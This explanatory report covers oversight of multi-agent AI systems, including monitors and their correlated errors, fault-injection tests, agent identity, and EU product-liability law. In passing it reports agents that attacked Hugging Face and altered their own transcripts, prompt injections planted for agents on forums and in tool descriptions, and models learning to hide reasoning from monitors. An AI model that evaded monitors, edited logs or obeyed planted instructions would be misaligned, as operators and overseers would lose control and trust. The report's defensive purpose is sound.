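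Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, usually in ordinary language. Reid and colleagues warn that this text can differ from the strategy a model actually follows. They still consider it one of the best tools available, because the model uses it as a scratch pad and cannot complete some tasks without writing certain content there. The agents' actions alone had not shown why they attacked Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues relied on the agents' written reasoning to correct the first explanation.

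Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's internal state can contain information that its words omit. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the failing step in a log from the internal activity of small open models. On short logs, a 7-billion-parameter model named the right step at most 14 per cent of the time when asked, but a probe recovered it 48 per cent of the time. The experiment concerned answers rather than long chains of reasoning, and it didn't probe the large commercial models. Training a probe also requires examples with known answers.

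If an agent writes that it will avoid a check, somebody should therefore investigate, but innocent-looking written reasoning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. According to Reid and colleagues, models reason in readable language largely because they learned from human writing, and training them for better performance could push them towards reasoning that is more efficient but harder to read. Training an agent to score well with its monitor could also teach it to hide what the monitor looks for, so Reid and colleagues advise against using monitors' scores in training. A firm that only buys a model cannot enforce this and has to rely on the developer.

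### Can reviewers reconstruct what happened?

A log of every message may still be unreadable. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a short form to each handoff that lists the objective, the sender, the receiver, the delegated task and the relevant context. In the shop, a reviewer could read "refund one of two lamps, order 5117" without opening the full exchange. The form helps most if software rejects forms with empty required fields. Otherwise the service agent could leave out the number of lamps, and the orders agent would still have to guess how many to refund.

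They also recommend a map of how information flows between agents. The refund map would have an arrow from the customer's message to the service agent, and others onward to the orders and payment agents. It would also show that no arrow leads to the payment agent from the warehouse, which has the count of returned lamps. Shared files belong on the map too, each labeled with who made it and on what evidence. In the AI Village case, such a label would have distinguished the empty file an agent had created from a real contact list.

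Reid and colleagues propose testing these aids by sampling finished tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct them. The reviewers explain what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where a person could have intervened. The organisation then measures the reviewers' accuracy, time taken, missed handoffs and confidence. Confidence matters because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong account will repair the wrong thing. Some of the sampled tasks should contain planted faults, because otherwise there is no reliable answer to check the reviewers' accounts against.

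The Hugging Face investigation shows how difficult reconstruction is without such preparation. Wijk and colleagues began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received a broader set, about 1,300 in all, and substantially revised their report. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents cannot change them.

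The investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, and its AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to check. A firm investigating an £80 refund can't spend on that scale, so its records need to be usable from the start.

### Testing the parts together

Each of the shop's agents could pass a test on its own. The service agent writes polite, accurate requests, the orders agent gives the correct total for any order number, and the payment agent pays the amount it is told to pay. The fault appears only when the service agent shortens a message and the orders agent then assumes that the refund covers the whole order.

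Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the complete system, starting in an isolated environment with few agents and few permitted actions. The shop could begin with invented customers and imaginary money. Next, the agents could process real requests without paying anything, while staff handled the same requests and compared the results. After that, the agents might make real refunds of up to £20. At each stage, the shop would let the agents do more only if its controls had worked.

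Testers should also deliberately cause faults, such as delaying a response, corrupting a result or switching off an agent, and see whether the rest of the system contains the damage. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, shortened or altered one message in a run and compared the outcome with an undisturbed run. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair, with three models and three arrangements of agents. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, a verifier checks the worker's evidence, and a final agent decides. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor delegates the task and judges the result. The "flat" arrangement resembles the sequential one but also sends the worker's evidence directly to the agent that decides.

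A fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2 per cent of those runs failed. The researchers could determine whether the system had given an immediate warning in 8,335 failures. It had given none in 20.7 per cent of these, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of fault.

| Fault | Failures with no immediate warning |
|---|---|
| Part of a message missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message repeated | 10.0% |
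| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost, or deadline missed | 0% |

When a message is missing, the process usually stops because the next agent has nothing to work with. When a message is only shortened, the next agent may accept it as complete. In one run, a verifier accepted evidence with three required fields missing, as the orders agent did with the lamps.

After a fault, the flat arrangement completed 53.0 per cent of runs, compared with 3.3 per cent for the sequential arrangement and 3.2 per cent for the hierarchical one. This was mainly because the evidence had an extra route that the fault did not affect. When one fault affected every route, attempts to recover the evidence failed. The result therefore supports giving the deciding agent a second source of evidence, which would also help in a hierarchy. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3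 to 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while switching models fixed at most 4.5 per cent, though none of the three models was among the strongest available.

The researchers caused every fault on purpose, so these failure rates don't predict how often a working system will fail. They also applied a strict standard, counting the run with the three missing fields as a failure because the evidence for its answer was incomplete, even though the answer was right. Results varied greatly by task, so a shop can't safely rely on a test that someone else ran on programming tasks. In the flat arrangement, altered messages ruined 99.6 per cent of shopping runs but only 3.1 per cent of software repairs, while incomplete messages ruined 53.0 per cent of shopping runs and 100 per cent of software repairs.

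Deliberate test faults need clear labels, or someone may later mistake them for real breakdowns. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that keeps one trace across all the agents and marks each fault at the handoff or model call where the tester introduced it.

Short tests also miss problems that take time to develop. Suppose one handoff in 1,000 introduces a false statement into the agents' shared notes. A test with 20 handoffs has about a 2 per cent chance of including such an error, while a run with 5,000 has a more than 99 per cent chance. Many short tests could also find the error, but they would not show what happens after agents have reread and summarised it fifty times. Reid and colleagues cite research in which models became worse at withholding private information as conversations grew longer, so a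 single-exchange test understates that risk.

No organisation can test everything. If each agent can be in four relevant states, three agents have 64 possible combinations and ten have more than a million. The same starting point can also lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat runs. Reid and colleagues describe a wide gap between the simplified simulations now in use and real deployment, where agents adapt to one another and the links between them change. Passing a test is evidence about the version tested, and that evidence becomes weaker when the shop changes a model or adds a fourth agent.

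### Can AI monitors check one another?

Many organisations use another AI model as a monitor, and some use several. As with the invoice checker described earlier, how much a second monitor helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same ones.

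For two monitors with the same miss rate p, the share that both miss is:

p² + φp(1 − p)

Here φ measures how strongly their mistakes coincide, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. With p = 0.1 and φ = 0.39, the pair misses about 4.5 per cent, more than four times the 1 per cent it would miss if the mistakes were unrelated.

The figure of 0.39 is the average that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found among nine models from seven families. The models judged how two sentences were related in 1,000 cases, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of actual judges:

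k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong together in 51 cases, but if their mistakes had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right about 91 per cent of the time.

Studies of other tasks find the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not necessarily make more independent monitors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation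 of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

The studies differ on whether a panel is still worth having. In Kohli's main test the panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8, and in two other tests the best member scored higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 per cent. But the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked labels for online shopping, did better than every individual judge, although its 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 independent votes. A panel probably helps more when no member is clearly the best, and a firm often can't know beforehand which member is best.

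None of these experiments tested monitors watching agents at work, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. A firm can measure the overlap by planting errors. If it plants 200 and each monitor misses 20, about 2 errors should get past both monitors if they fail independently. If 9 get past both, the overlap is close to Kohli's average. The firm should count the errors that both miss, because each monitor catches 90 per cent in either case.

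A majority vote is also a poor rule for catching rare dangers. In the Colombian study, at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A firm could instead pause an action whenever any monitor objects. This catches more errors but raises more false alarms. If each of ten monitors independently flagged 2 per cent of harmless actions, about 18 per cent would trigger at least one alarm, which would soon overload the people who answer the alarms.

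Monitors from different developers are somewhat less likely to make the same errors. In *SynthAVE*, the errors of judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 across families. The monitor should also differ from the agent it watches. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

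Giving a monitor different evidence may help more than changing its model. Two monitors that read only the service agent's shortened request would both approve £80, whoever built them. A simple program could compare the refund with the price of the goods the warehouse scanned as returned. It would find one lamp and limit the refund to £40, however convincing the request was. It would also block a legitimate £10 payment to apologise for a late delivery, so an employee would still have to handle exceptions.

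## Who can intervene and who is liable when the systems belong to different organisations?

The shop in the refund example could trace its mistake because it owned all three agents and could read their logs. If the payment agent had belonged to a bank, the shop would have needed the bank's help to read the agent's log, pause the agent or recover the money. Reid and colleagues describe arrangements that could restore some of this control, but most need either an agreement among the companies or a public service that nobody has built. The law mostly determines who pays after the harm, and the European Union's liability rules change in December 2026.

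### What a company cannot do to another company's agent

The manufacturer that buys pumps can test its own agent, read its settings and check its log. It cannot inspect the distributor's selling agent in the same way, because the distributor keeps the model, the instructions and the log. The manufacturer may not even know whether both agents run on the same model and so are prone to the same errors.

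The manufacturer can stop its own agent or refuse further messages, but it cannot switch off the distributor's agent. This matters most when a fault spreads. For example, a market-research agent might read a web forum where an attacker has hidden instructions for AI agents, and copy them into a summary for a supplier's agent. The company running the market-research agent could halt it but could not remove the instructions from the supplier's agent. Each company would see only a small oddity on its own side, such as an unexpected request to an outside service. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

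Reversing an exchange, whether of goods or data, also takes the other company's cooperation. If the manufacturer's agent gives the distributor a customer's home address, it may not pass on the limits the customer set on its use. If the manufacturer later deletes its copy, the distributor still has its own. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies agree in advance on a joint plan for leaks.

An agent can also leave a protected setting without anyone deciding that it should. Even a marketplace's good rules stop protecting an agent if it accepts another agent's suggestion to continue the conversation elsewhere. According to Reid and colleagues, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated something similar. Its hidden instructions led an OpenClaw agent to set up a new chat connection, through which the agent accepted messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. Besides limiting which services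 its agent can reach, a company can have the agent read links from other agents as text without following them.

### Common definitions

Suppose the two agents agree on a "deadline" of 1 June for the pumps. The manufacturer's agent treats this as the day the pumps arrive, and the distributor's agent treats it as the day they leave the warehouse. Neither agent reports a problem, because each acts correctly under its own definition. Software that checks message formats won't find the problem either, because 1 June is a valid date.

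Reid and colleagues recommend that the companies' agreement define important terms, such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". It should also settle whose interpretation applies in a dispute. Otherwise, each company can truthfully say that its agent did as it was told. This remedy depends on someone identifying the ambiguous terms in advance, but the terms that cause trouble often seemed too obvious to define.

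### Identities and signed records

Before the distributor accepts an order, it needs to know which company the buying agent acts for. A digital credential can establish this. An issuer that both companies trust checks that the manufacturer is who it claims to be and signs a credential for its agent. The agent presents the credential with its order, and the distributor's software checks the issuer's signature and the expiry date. Some credentials can also confirm a single fact without revealing the details behind it. For example, a credential could confirm that the manufacturer has enough money for the order without showing its bank balance.

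A valid credential mainly lets the distributor know whom to call, or sue, if the agent orders 5,000 pumps by mistake. It does not show whether the agent is behaving sensibly.

Identity also makes it possible to join the two companies' records. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the record of its own agents' actions. A signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Suppose the manufacturer's signed record shows an order for 50 pumps and the distributor's shows an order for 500. Either company could still change its entry later and sign the new version, so Reid and colleagues also want a shared log in which any later change would show. An investigator who sees the mismatch in that log knows to look at what happened between the two entries.

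The signature proves only that the company vouched for the record. A company could sign a false entry, or its agent could record an action that never took place. Taint tracing gives each piece of data a lasting tag that shows where it came from. If a hidden instruction passed through four companies, investigators could follow the tags back to the forum post where it started, provided all four companies kept them.

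### Testing and watching the whole group

No company can by itself test another's agent, so Reid and colleagues propose shared test environments in which each company enters its own agent. A group of pump buyers and sellers could trade there for a week with imaginary money. The testers could also take over one agent and see whether the others pass on its instructions. A company without access to such an environment can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, perhaps from copies of its own agent. Tests against imitations are less convincing, because the imitations behave as the company assumes the real agents will.

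Companies could also share incident reports. If one distributor discovers that a product-comparison tool has been sending data to an attacker, every other user of the tool needs to know that day. But a report may embarrass the company that files it, while most of the benefit goes to others. Reid and colleagues would therefore make reporting a condition of taking part.

Some harms don't appear in any one company's records. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. These were ordinary algorithms that had no way to communicate with one another. Each station's log would have shown sensible responses to its competitors' prices. Only somebody who could compare all the stations' prices would have seen the pattern, and the stations had no reason to look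 for it because they were making more money.

A marketplace operator can make this comparison, and could suspend agents whose prices move together suspiciously. But the operator would then hold detailed information about every participant's business, which is a serious drawback if it also sells goods on its own marketplace. Relying on each company's restraint isn't a good alternative, because when companies share a resource, one that limits its own agents leaves more for those that don't. In simulations of shared fisheries and pastures that Reid and colleagues describe, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available.

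### What existed by August 2026

The table summarises Reid and colleagues' account of how far each arrangement had progressed.

| Arrangement | State in August 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions | Proposed as part of agreements between companies | Meanings that hold beyond one agreement |
| Recognising agents in card payments | In use | Coverage of anything besides the payment |
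| Verifiable digital identities | Mature technical standards | A widely trusted issuer |
| Records signed by each company | Proposed | A shared log that all participants trust |
| Joint test environments | Several in development | A permanent one open to many companies |
| Reputation scores for agents | Early versions in development | Protection against fake identities and overgenerous reports |
| Monitoring of all participants | Proposed for marketplaces, absent on the open web | On the open web, an operator placed to do it |
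| Stopping a failure across several platforms | Proposed | A body to coordinate it, and legal protection for whoever orders the halt |

Payment firms have made the most progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services at about the same time.

Outside payments, agents need an institution to issue identities more than they need new technology. Reid and colleagues compare this with secure websites before Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a site's identity. Let's Encrypt helped make secure connections nearly universal. Nobody provides a similar service for agents, and Reid and colleagues think the task may suit a standards body with government funding. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents,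 but it has no incentive to issue one to an agent that someone runs on a home computer.

Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central service that everyone consults. Current systems mostly avoid the problem by making credentials expire quickly. A thief can use a one-hour credential for at most an hour, but an agent that runs for 30 days needs about 720 of them. A single month-long credential would cover the whole run, but a thief might be able to use it for weeks.

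Protocols that connect agents, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for connecting them to tools, specify how to format a message or call a tool, but they don't establish whether the tool is safe. Reid and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of the tools on such connections in early 2025 and in 62 per cent a year later. They also cite experiments in which poisoned tool descriptions were highly effective against agents. If publishers signed their tools, an agent could check who published a tool and whether anyone had altered it since, but it would still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

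Competing standards could make all this harder. If two companies build agents with different suppliers' software, the agents may be unable to check each other's identity, even if both suppliers nominally follow the same standard. Reid and colleagues found no institution clearly responsible for connecting these systems.

### Dealing with strangers

On the open web, a company's AI agent deals with parties that aren't bound by any agreement with the company. The company can restrict the agent so tightly that a hostile party gains little, or give it more freedom and rely on standards that some of these parties have voluntarily adopted.

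The first approach suits an agent like Buddy, which helps customers of the hardware retailer Bunnings choose from a product catalogue. A customer may send her own agent to talk to Buddy, but if Buddy can only describe products, her agent can't obtain a refund or another customer's address, however persuasive it is. The same limit would also prevent Buddy from solving an unusual problem.

The second approach asks more of everyone. The agent has to find others that follow the same standard, verify that they really do, and connect to services such as identity registries and reputation scores. Those services can themselves come under attack. In a Sybil attack, one party pretends to be many. Suppose ten real customers each give a seller one star out of five, and the seller creates 90 false customers that each give it five stars:

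(10 × 1 + 90 × 5) / 100 = 4.6

A buying agent would see an excellent seller. If the system could tell that one principal controlled all 90 accounts and counted their reviews as one, the average would be (10 × 1 + 5) / 11, or about 1.4. This remedy requires tying each agent to a verified person or company, and the issuer needed to do that is still missing. On Moltbook, researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Some people may have honest reasons to run several agents.

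Agents are too poor at judging strangers to make up for this. Reid and colleagues describe tests based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. The agents playing the deceiver won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced between competent human players. In other experiments, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

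For now, this evidence supports using narrow agents wherever a mistake could be serious. A company can still take part in voluntary standards and give its agent slightly more freedom with parties that follow them, for example by letting it place orders of up to £50, an amount the company can afford to lose. The two approaches also mix in practice. When an agent pays a stranger through a card network, the network's rules govern the payment, but nobody governs the stranger's description of the goods.

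### What European law requires, and from when

Three European laws bear on linked products, and each covers a different part of the problem.

| Law | Main relevance to linked systems | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as employment and credit; from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
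| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must secure products that contain software or connect to networks | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers must compensate people harmed by defective products, including software | Products marketed or first used after 8 December 2026 |

Article 14 is the closest of the three to human control, since it requires the powers to interpret, override and stop described at the start. But it covers only high-risk systems, and its application has been delayed. The listed uses were due to come under the rules on 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed this by 16 months and gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. The National Law Review reports that the amending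 law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The same law narrows the definition of a "safety component", which is one of the ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The definition now covers systems that their makers intend to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and excludes those intended solely for convenience or automation. An assistant that opens doors for its owner's convenience would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even if opening the wrong door could cause great damage.

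The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, including connected locks and sensors. As adopted, it requires a manufacturer to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. This could help the makers of linked products, who might otherwise hear about the flaw much later. But the law deals with security, and a secure lock can still carry out a mistaken command from an assistant its owner trusts.

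Liability matters once these measures have failed. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces rules from 1985. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof that they were careless. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected from 9 December. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules, so for some years a single home may contain devices under both.

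### A door that should have stayed shut

Suppose a resident buys three products in 2027: an assistant from company A, a hall sensor from company B and an electronic lock from company C. She tells the assistant to open the door for couriers only when someone is at home. The sensor sends "presence: yes" when anything has moved in the hall during the last ten minutes, as B's manual explains. A's assistant treats this message as confirmation that a person is in. One morning, while she is out, the cat crosses the hall, a stranger rings the bell, and the assistant unlocks the door. When the resident comes home, she surprises the stranger inside and he breaks her wrist.

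Each company had some of the knowledge or control needed to prevent this. B knew what the message meant but may not have known that anyone had connected its sensor to a lock. A knew that its assistant was about to open a door because of the message, and could have checked whether the resident's phone was at home or asked her to approve. C's lock received a valid command from a permitted sender and had no way to detect that the reason for it was wrong, but C could have required a second confirmation for any remote unlocking. The resident could have stopped the assistant if it had alerted her, but the stranger would have needed only a few seconds to get inside.

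| Company | Possible defect in its product | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| A (assistant) | It misread a documented message and opened a door as a result | The word "presence" was misleading |
| B (sensor) | It used a label that other products in a smart home would foreseeably misread | The manual defined the label, and the sensor did what the manual described |
| C (lock) | It opened on a remote command without a further check, although mistaken commands are foreseeable | The command was valid, and the assistant was not part of C's product |

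Under the directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective would have to consider, among other circumstances, the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. B therefore can't defend its sensor just by showing that it works well alone. A's position looks the weakest, because its assistant had access to the lock and relied on a meaning that B's manual contradicted. It doesn't matter whether the assistant runs on A's servers or in the house.

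C might also be liable for the assistant. The explanatory recitals in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) give a voice assistant that controls products as an example of a service that can count as a component. If C sold the lock with A's assistant as an advertised feature, C would be liable for the assistant's defects along with A. C would not be liable for them merely because it made the lock compatible with the assistant or recommended A's brand. This gives makers a reason to allow connections without endorsing them, which might leave residents with combinations that have been tested less.

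If the court finds more than one company liable, the resident can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves. The intruder's crime does not reduce what they owe her, but her own negligence might, for instance if she had ignored an update that would have corrected the assistant's reading. A's terms of service cannot exclude its liability, and a warning that automations are "for convenience only" would not by itself make an unsafe product safe.

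### What the resident has to prove

The resident must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Her broken wrist is easy to prove, but proving the defect and causation depends on records that mostly belong to the companies. The directive helps her in several steps.

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the time the door opened and proof that nobody was home.
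2. The court can then order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if she shows an obvious malfunction, or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
4. If the case is still too technically difficult for her to prove, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company may try to prove the opposite.

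She does not have to explain how the assistant's AI model works to show that the case is too difficult. The recitals list machine learning as one kind of complexity that courts should consider.

The directive's disclosure rule helps her less when several companies are involved, because it applies only to the defendant. If she sues only C, she may learn that the lock received a valid command, but little about why the assistant sent it. The directive leaves the disclosure of evidence by third parties to national law. If she sued all three companies, the rule would cover all their records, but the case would be more expensive and riskier. Signed records with a common reference number for each event would help her. So would a rule requiring products to keep logs, because a product that lacks a legally required log is presumed defective.

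She normally has three years to start a case from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and which company to hold liable. The right to compensation usually ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Harm the directive does not cover

The directive protects people against certain losses only: death, injury including recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data such as deleted photographs. It doesn't list theft, so the resident might need another legal basis to recover stolen jewellery. A privacy leak or a purely financial loss doesn't qualify by itself either.

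The manufacturer whose agent bought the wrong pumps therefore gets nothing under these rules, and Hugging Face would get nothing for the July 2026 attack on its servers. Companies have to rely on contracts, or on ordinary law about careless or wrongful conduct. Two companies that trade under a standing contract can agree beforehand who pays, but a company harmed by a stranger's agent first has to find out whose agent it was.

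The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a business. If the resident had installed an assistant written by a volunteer, she could not use these rules against the volunteer. But C would be liable for the software's defects if it had sold its lock with the same software built in.

On the same facts, the resident would have a harder case in Great Britain than in France, partly because of how British law defines a product. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European rules, defines a product as goods or electricity and doesn't mention software. She could still argue that faulty software made C's lock defective, because the lock is plainly goods. A claim against A would be much less certain if the assistant existed only on A's servers, and she might have to prove that A had been careless. The Act also lacks the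 new directive's presumptions about defects that are too technical to prove.

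## What do the proposed practices leave unaddressed?

Liability rules mostly help after someone suffers harm. Preventing harm depends on whether makers and organisations follow the practices described so far, and whether those practices work. There is limited evidence on either question, and the guidance hardly mentions some of the people whom linked systems affect.

### How many makers follow the practices

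*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent AI agents at the end of 2025. It covers eight kinds of safety information for each agent, and no public information was found for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers documented a pause or stop control for 20 agents. Four others run autonomously without a documented one, and some business platforms only let customers stop all their agents at once. No public information was found about outside testing of 23 agents.

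A blank in the index means the researchers found no public information about a control, which may still exist. They also didn't test the agents, so a documented stop button may not work. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies offered substantive comments. Customers choosing an agent have much the same information as the researchers did, so they can't plan on using an undocumented control.

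In *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026) checked whether 491 makers of connected devices give security researchers a way to report a flaw. Of these, 199 (40.5 per cent) did, up from 35.6 per cent a year earlier and 9.7 per cent in 2018. Only 136 also said how quickly they would respond. Of 68 makers new to the list, 16 had a reporting policy. Such a policy is one of the easiest practices to adopt, since it needs little more than a web page and someone to read the messages. The figures don't show how many makers let a resident override or stop a device, which takes more work.

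Security standards have a similar problem. At a June 2025 session of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), speakers complained that technical bodies had written standards for most known weaknesses but that few organisations used them. The summary in Digital Watch's *Dynamic Coalition Collaborative Session* (2025) puts adoption at "often below 50%" but cites no survey, so the figure is only a rough impression. A month earlier, at EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF, Wout de Natris said his coalition's research had found that governments mostly do not buy connected products that are secure by design, according to the automatic transcript in EuroDIG's *Resilience of IoT Ecosystems* (2025).

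These audits cover makers and buyers of technology. They don't show how many firms using AI agents check whether their reviewers catch errors, or how many have rehearsed a shutdown.

### Do the practices reduce harm?

Most of the evidence for the practices comes from simulations, laboratory tests and companies' accounts of their own products. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is some of the best evidence, but it was not a test in real use either. Developers could publish more of what they already know. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they examined.

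A firm could test a control in real use by applying it to a random half of its agents' actions and comparing the harm in each half. Serious mistakes are rare, so the test has to be large. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful without the control and one in 2,000 with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of actions needed in each half is about:

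n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 47,000. The firm in the earlier example, whose 40 agents together take 1,200 actions an hour, would produce both halves in 78 hours. But someone would then have to find the 70 or so harmful actions among 94,000, and reading every action at two minutes each would take more than 3,100 hours. A small firm whose agent places 50 orders a day would need five years just to collect the data.

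Companies that run agents for thousands of customers are in the best position to test controls in trials, preferably with outside researchers checking the results, since these companies also sell the agents. It would be wrong to withhold a control that might prevent a serious injury, so trials make more sense for controls of doubtful value, such as a second approval for moderately risky actions. Trials also can't measure protection against events as rare as the 2010 Flash Crash, so investigators have to learn about those from individual cases.

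### Near misses that outsiders never hear about

Few of those cases become public. Reid and colleagues note that the main collections, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, record harms only once they are public. The most dramatic failures therefore dominate the records, and nobody collects the subtler ones that firms discover and contain themselves.

Contained failures are particularly useful for judging controls. Suppose agents at various firms try to make 100 wrong payments, and spending limits stop 95 of them. The other five cause losses, and some reach the news. An outsider sees only the limits' failures, although the limits worked 95 per cent of the time. Other firms also don't learn which mistakes the agents tend to make.

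A regulator or industry body could make reporting less embarrassing by collecting reports in confidence and publishing only the patterns. The reporting of security flaws is a partial model. Panesar and colleagues describe a process in which a researcher first tells the maker privately. The maker usually acknowledges the report within 24 to 48 hours and often fixes the flaw within 30 to 90 days, and the two then agree on publication.

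Such a system also has to protect the person who reports. In 2018 a researcher used the City of York Council's reporting scheme to warn that its recycling app exposed users' personal data. The council reported him to the police, who concluded that he had not broken computer misuse law. An employee who reports that an agent nearly paid a fraudster would want to know that her employer won't react the same way.

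The comparison is limited because anyone can buy a lock and look for flaws in it, but usually only the firm can see what its agent almost did. The scheme would therefore depend on firms reporting this voluntarily or being legally required to. The EU's new reporting duty for connected products covers flaws that attackers are exploiting, so it would not cover a mistake an agent made without an attacker's involvement.

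### Approving an agent that could do almost anything

Before an organisation deploys a new system, its risk staff normally list what it will do and assess each activity. This doesn't work for a general-purpose agent. An agent that has 20 tools and makes five tool calls can follow any of 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences, before counting what it might write or whom it might contact. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. Restricting the agent to narrow tasks avoids this problem but removes much of the reason for having a general-purpose agent.

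They suggest two alternatives but regard neither as settled. One is for the organisation to approve each of the agent's plans instead of approving the agent once. An assessor who can't judge everything an agent might do with a company's email can still judge a plan to send one reminder to 30 late payers. But many agents would produce many plans, and reviewers would again be overloaded.

The organisation could also treat the agent like an apprentice and trust it with more as its record grows. But an agent's record may not carry over to new work. Ordering pumps correctly 300 times shows little about how an agent would handle a contract dispute. Reid and colleagues add that an agent, unlike an apprentice, can't be answerable for what it does, so a person still has to be.

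An assessor can sometimes limit the possible damage without listing every activity. If an agent can spend at most £500 a day and can't send anything outside the firm, the assessor knows its maximum spending whichever of the 3.2 million sequences it follows. This works well for money, but there is no similar limit on the harm from bad advice that an employee might act on. Risk departments can set spending and access limits now, but standards bodies will probably have to develop a method that different firms and auditors would accept.

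### Competing standards

Software agents are converging on a standard for using tools but not on one for communicating with each other. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied support Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for tools. Only six, all business products, support Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents.

Agents also identify themselves to websites in different ways. The developers of seven agents publish stable names and network addresses that websites can check. Six agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Many websites block automated visitors, so an agent that identifies itself as automated may be turned away while one posing as an ordinary browser gets in. Better technical standards won't fix this unless websites also give some advantage to agents that identify themselves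 accurately.

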